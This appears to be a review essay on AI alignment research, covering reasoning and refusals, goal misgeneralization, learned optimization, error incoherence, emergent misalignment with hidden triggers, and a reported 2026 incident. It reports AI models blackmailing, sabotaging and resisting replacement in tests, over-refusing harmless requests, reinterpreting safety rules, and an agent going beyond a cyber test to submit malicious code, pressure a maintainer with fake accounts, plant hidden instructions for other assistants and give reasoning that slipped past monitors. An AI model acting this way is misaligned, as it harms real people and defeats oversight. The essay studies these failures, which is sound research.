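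In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything can look ideal when only unsafe answers are measured. Thinking left a model's usual decision to answer or refuse unchanged on 70% to 97% of requests, and no model consistently improved on both kinds. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, became more cautious about both. Its training may account for the difference, since it comes from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment.

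Ri and colleagues also looked for the point at which the models decided. A simple classifier could read the eventual decision from a model's internal signals at the first token of reasoning, with an accuracy of 76% to 88% where guessing would give 50%. They then cut chains of thought short at various points and generated eight answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the remaining uncertainty is

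4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, roughly the value if 95% of the answers from each point agreed. About 74% of the later passages that appeared to change direction came after the outcome was nearly certain.

Deciding early is reasonable when a request is clearly harmful or harmless. But these models also showed little sign of reconsidering their early decisions on difficult requests, and existing methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly made them refuse more.

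*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared the fast and slow (thinking) modes of ten open models. The slow mode tended to be less safe on plain harmful requests, but it was usually safer when an attacker supplied the opening words of the model's answer. On one set of requests, GPT-OSS-120B complied with 35.2% in fast mode and none in slow mode.

### Knowing the policy and using it

If models mainly fail to recall a rule, reminding them of it should help. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* presents evidence that models trained to refuse already have the knowledge they need. Sampling several answers to each request and selecting the best made the models much safer. However, some of that improvement would occur even if refusals were random, because a model that refuses an attack on 20% of attempts will refuse at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. The paper's training method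 provides better evidence. Models that learned to reason about written guidelines for each request resisted unfamiliar attacks better, though they had also learned from additional data.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tested giving models safety codes at inference, so that they did not have to recall them. This consistently made models less helpful but only sometimes made them safer. The paper's analysis suggests that a list of rules encourages models to match requests against it, so they refuse harmless requests that resemble an entry and accept dangerous ones that the list omits. Training models to reason with illustrative cases made them safer and reduced unnecessary refusals. The examples from which a model learned to apply the rules therefore mattered more than whether it could recall them.

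### Training on reasons

A developer can also put the reasons for a rule into the training data, whether or not the model later thinks before it answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could protect itself or advance a goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases.

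| Additional training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

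The researchers added instructions to the model's prompt to get responses with more reasoning, such as one asking it to think carefully about its role, and deleted these instructions before training. The model always behaved well in both 30-million-token datasets, but the datasets differed in how it explained itself. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with equal numbers of transcripts and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

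The advice data is the stronger test of generalization because the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the model only gave advice, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave.

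These datasets had extended thinking turned off, so the reasons appeared in ordinary answers. Training on reasons can therefore improve conduct without training a separate chain of thought. But the trained model could still write out its reasoning during a test, and it often explicitly rejected blackmail before acting. To find out whether it needed that reasoning, an experimenter would have to make it act without any.

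Training directly on situations like the tests also made the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) likewise attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the underlying base model.

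In another experiment, they tried to change those expectations with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to behave better. But later RL improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values, so better recall does not by itself produce better judgement.

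### Reasons compared with reasoning

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared this approach with a version of deliberative alignment. In a preliminary experiment, they trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political opinions. Because the fine-tuning data was the same, the explanations determined how the models generalized.

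The researchers then tested two larger models as email agents. Each model discovered that it might be replaced and could harm the company or its staff to prevent this. All the fine-tuning used only simple conversations.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with a chain of thought about the rules | 48% | 14% |
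| Documents explaining the rules, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents and then on conversations without a chain of thought also worked better than training on conversations with one. This is good evidence that training a model on reasons can matter more than training it to reason. However, the comparison used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment and omitted RL. With up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero misconduct, so a harder test would be needed to distinguish them.

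A model that has been given the reasons for a rule may still argue its way around it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) objects that training also rewards reasoning about a policy, so a model may learn to discuss a rule well without the rule governing what it does. Li and colleagues saw a related failure, in which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. They compared documents that only stated five rules with documents that also explained them, and with others of the same length that added more detailed rules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules in this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

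## Learned goals in systems that plan and reason

In most of the experiments so far, researchers measured whether a system could still do its task in a new situation, and a system that failed usually did the task badly. For alignment, the greater worry is a system that does the wrong task well, such as a model that uses its reasoning to reinterpret a safety rule and justify a harmful action. A system's abilities and its goals can carry over to a new situation separately, and this may be more or less dangerous in systems that search and reason than in systems that rely on stored behaviour.

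### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues used RL to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

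The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization. In training, going right had earned as much reward as getting the coin, and the agent had learned a goal closer to going right.

The agent could not have worked out which goal was right by computing for longer, because both goals fitted every training level, just as two opposite causal stories fitted the same correlation in Emadi's proof. Different training data could separate the goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the failure became less common as the share of such levels grew. DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of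 the level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in it. This remedy is easy to apply when someone already knows which regularity in the training data caused the failure, but a developer who trains a language model on much of the internet has to guess.

With a later method, the agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in levels with moved coins, without any information about reward. Such levels show that the coin and the wall can be in different places, but not which of them the developer cares about, so the method must include an assumption about that.

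### The argument about learned search

The CoinRun agent picked each move in a single pass through its network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), that the problem could be worse in a network that searches. They distinguish being optimised for something from optimising for something. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights, but most networks it produces do not search for anything. If one does, by comparing possible plans against a goal of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

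1. Training on varied tasks favours networks that search.
2. Search lets a network stay capable in situations it never met in training.
3. Training rewards behaviour and does not check the goal behind it, so the network's goal may match the intended one only on the training data.
4. In a new situation, the network may therefore pursue the wrong goal with skill.

A toy calculation in the paper supports the claim about variety. Suppose training has an amount P of optimising power to spend on N equally common kinds of situation. It can spend everything on tuning a response to each kind, or it can invest an amount x in a search procedure that contributes f(x) in every situation. Each situation then gets

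(P − x)/N + f(x)

For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that a search procedure uses 100 units of it and adds 5 for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, the network does better without search (100 against 95), but with 100 kinds it does better with search (14 against 10). A preference for simple networks also favors search when there are many kinds of situation, because one search procedure can take up less room than many separate responses.

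### How well the argument holds up

The evidence that varied training leads to search is mixed. Leela's chess network learned to look ahead, but the maze networks learned only to fill in dead ends, and training on more varied mazes did not produce recognisable search. Reasoning models have more room to search than a single pass allows. Much of that search happens in text that people can read, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about search inside the network.

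Search preserves ability as long as what it relies on stays correct. It worked for GridCoder 2 on new puzzles because the program could check every step exactly. MuZero, which relied on a learned model, did far worse on new robot tasks, and Pang and Wang's reasoning model often dropped its best strategy on unfamiliar functions. A network whose search depends on learned parts may therefore lose much of its skill in the same situations where its goal goes wrong. That would make it less dangerous than the argument suggests, but also harder to predict.

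CoinRun supports the claim that a learned goal may not carry over out of distribution. It also weakens the case for the argument's focus on search, because the failure required no search beyond what a single forward pass through a network could perform.

Search can be the safer option if people supply the goal. In the two-door example, an engineer could have given the planner a different reward without retraining it. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe arises when a system learns its goal, as well as its search, from training. A language model is partly in that position. A user can state a goal in the prompt, but training determines how much weight the model gives it against other goals it has learned. I therefore expect search to be safer in some systems and more dangerous in others.

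### Are stored habits worse?

One can also argue that stored habits are the greater risk, because they are hard to inspect. Engineers can read a planner's goal if they wrote it as a separate reward function, and a chain of thought provides at least some text to examine. With a habit, they can observe only behaviour, and the CoinRun agent's behaviour looked right until the coin moved. Similarly, there was no warning that KataGo's value network misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

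Researchers can sometimes inspect what a network has learned. Once Knutson and colleagues had a candidate for DT-Net's algorithm, they could predict most of its mistakes on mazes with loops. But DT-Net is a small network with one simple task, and nobody can yet do the same for everything a large language model has learned.

On the other hand, an agent that has learned a habit of running to the right stops at the wall, while a system that plans can look for a way around it. The same wrong goal can therefore do more damage in a system that plans, through steps that nobody saw in training. A plan is also harder to contain afterwards, although it is easier to find in advance than a hidden habit.

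### Errors that do not repeat

Both worries assume that a failing system aims at something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the alternative, that capable models mostly fail by being inconsistent. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias, and if its answers scatter, much of the error is variance. Their main measure is

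error-incoherence = total variance / total error

with both totals taken over all the questions. It is 0 when the model always errs in the same way and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction. The weights stay fixed, so the variation comes from random sampling and from changes to the examples in the prompt.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer. Harder questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more incoherent errors, so the researchers also split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent. On programming tasks, errors were also more incoherent when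 the model took more actions.

By contrast, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. As in the tests by Gema and colleagues, the length a model chooses has to be distinguished from the length a user requests, and only the chosen length was associated with scattered errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation for this association that does not depend on the models: for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The experiment on longer and shorter halves does not rule this out.

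Averaging several attempts also helps, because the average of E answers has the same bias but 1/E of the variance. An agent cannot do this with actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model improves. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its error-incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, both parts of the error are smaller, but its error-incoherence is 80%.

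In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, and saw no reason to conclude that it would not pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that this would still be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be inconsistent between copies and over time unless developers had directly trained it towards a bad goal. He called the link between incoherence and task length "extremely robust" and the link with model size complex.

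In the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another reply from the research side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The measure compares separate attempts at a task, not the steps within one attempt, so a model that followed a different but well-organised plan each time could still score as incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

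In one experiment on learned optimisation, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. At test time, each transformer had to continue from its own earlier steps. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. However, every training example led to the same intended goal, and the data contained no competing goal like the wall in CoinRun, so the experiment could not show whether a network would learn the wrong one.

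The same limit affects the whole study. Its tasks mostly have known right answers and resemble tasks the models trained on. The share of error due to variance can change completely when the distribution shifts. In CoinRun's training levels, a skilled agent's few failures would mostly be accidents with monsters or lava, which differ from run to run. Once the coin has moved, the agent misses it repeatedly for the same reason. Hägele and colleagues also expect bias to dominate in very capable models if developers specify the training objective badly.

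### Narrow training that spreads into reasoning

A small amount of training can produce a consistent bad tendency. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. To study this in reasoning models, Chua, Betley and colleagues (*Thought Crime*, 2025) fine-tuned them on harmful data, such as bad medical, legal and security advice, with the chain of thought switched off, then switched it back on for testing.

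The models misbehaved well outside those subjects, giving deceptive answers, expressing a desire for tyrannical control and resisting being shut down. The fine-tuning contained no examples of bad reasoning, so a tendency the models had acquired from direct answers must have influenced their later reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues had found a benign counterpart, in which training on good explanations in ordinary answers improved a model's conduct when it had room to reason.

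Some chains of thought contained an open plan to trick the user. Others contained innocent-sounding justifications, such as that taking several sleeping pills at once is safe, and monitors that read the reasoning often missed these justifications. Chua and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A test without the trigger would not reveal the misbehavior, though the models could often describe the trigger when asked.

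### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces this to AI agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had access to the internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs.

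In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the point where the model was about to submit the code and gave it a summary of its work so far, as the testing software does whenever a long task outgrows the model's memory. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the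 real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

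The comparison is nearly matched, because the weights and the summary stayed the same and only the request differed. The model could make the right judgement when asked, but did not apply it when it had a task to finish. Deliberative alignment depends on the model acting on its judgements. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

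Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

By the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, an attack in every run is a consistent error. The original test was much less consistent because most of its runs stayed within bounds. The experiment began after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, so it shows how firmly the model kept to the plan, not how often it would adopt one. An error can vary a lot between runs early in a task and become almost certain later.

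Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
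| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

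### What written reasoning reveals about goals

The last two rows of the table show that written reasoning can reveal differences that actions don't. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved equally well, but their chains of thought suggest that GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack looked difficult. It might therefore attack if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. The two newer OpenAI models did attack more often.

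The models' reasoning was less informative when they attacked. In the replays of the original incident, models wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A reader checking the other transcripts for bad intent would have found no discussion of harm.

The reasons models did give were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in their answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was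 simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As it got further into the task, it also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably driven to complete the assigned task, and that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets a task go ahead.

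If so, the incident resembles CoinRun. In a training exercise where every target is simulated, finishing the task never harms anyone, so a model has no chance to learn whether finishing the task or avoiding harm matters more. This is a guess about the training data, and testing it would require Anthropic's records.

Motivated reasoning makes it harder to catch misconduct by monitoring a model's thoughts. In separate incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct in one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Models also talk about simulation outside tests, and OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its models' internal working traffic.

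A chain of thought therefore gives a possible reason for an action, and a researcher has to change the facts to test whether the action depends on that reason. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because the evidence pointed to a simulated maintainer, 16 pieces of contrary evidence should have made it attack less often.

A model's reasoning can also cast doubt on whether its good behaviour reflects good goals. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated exercises. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had better goals or were better at recognising a test.
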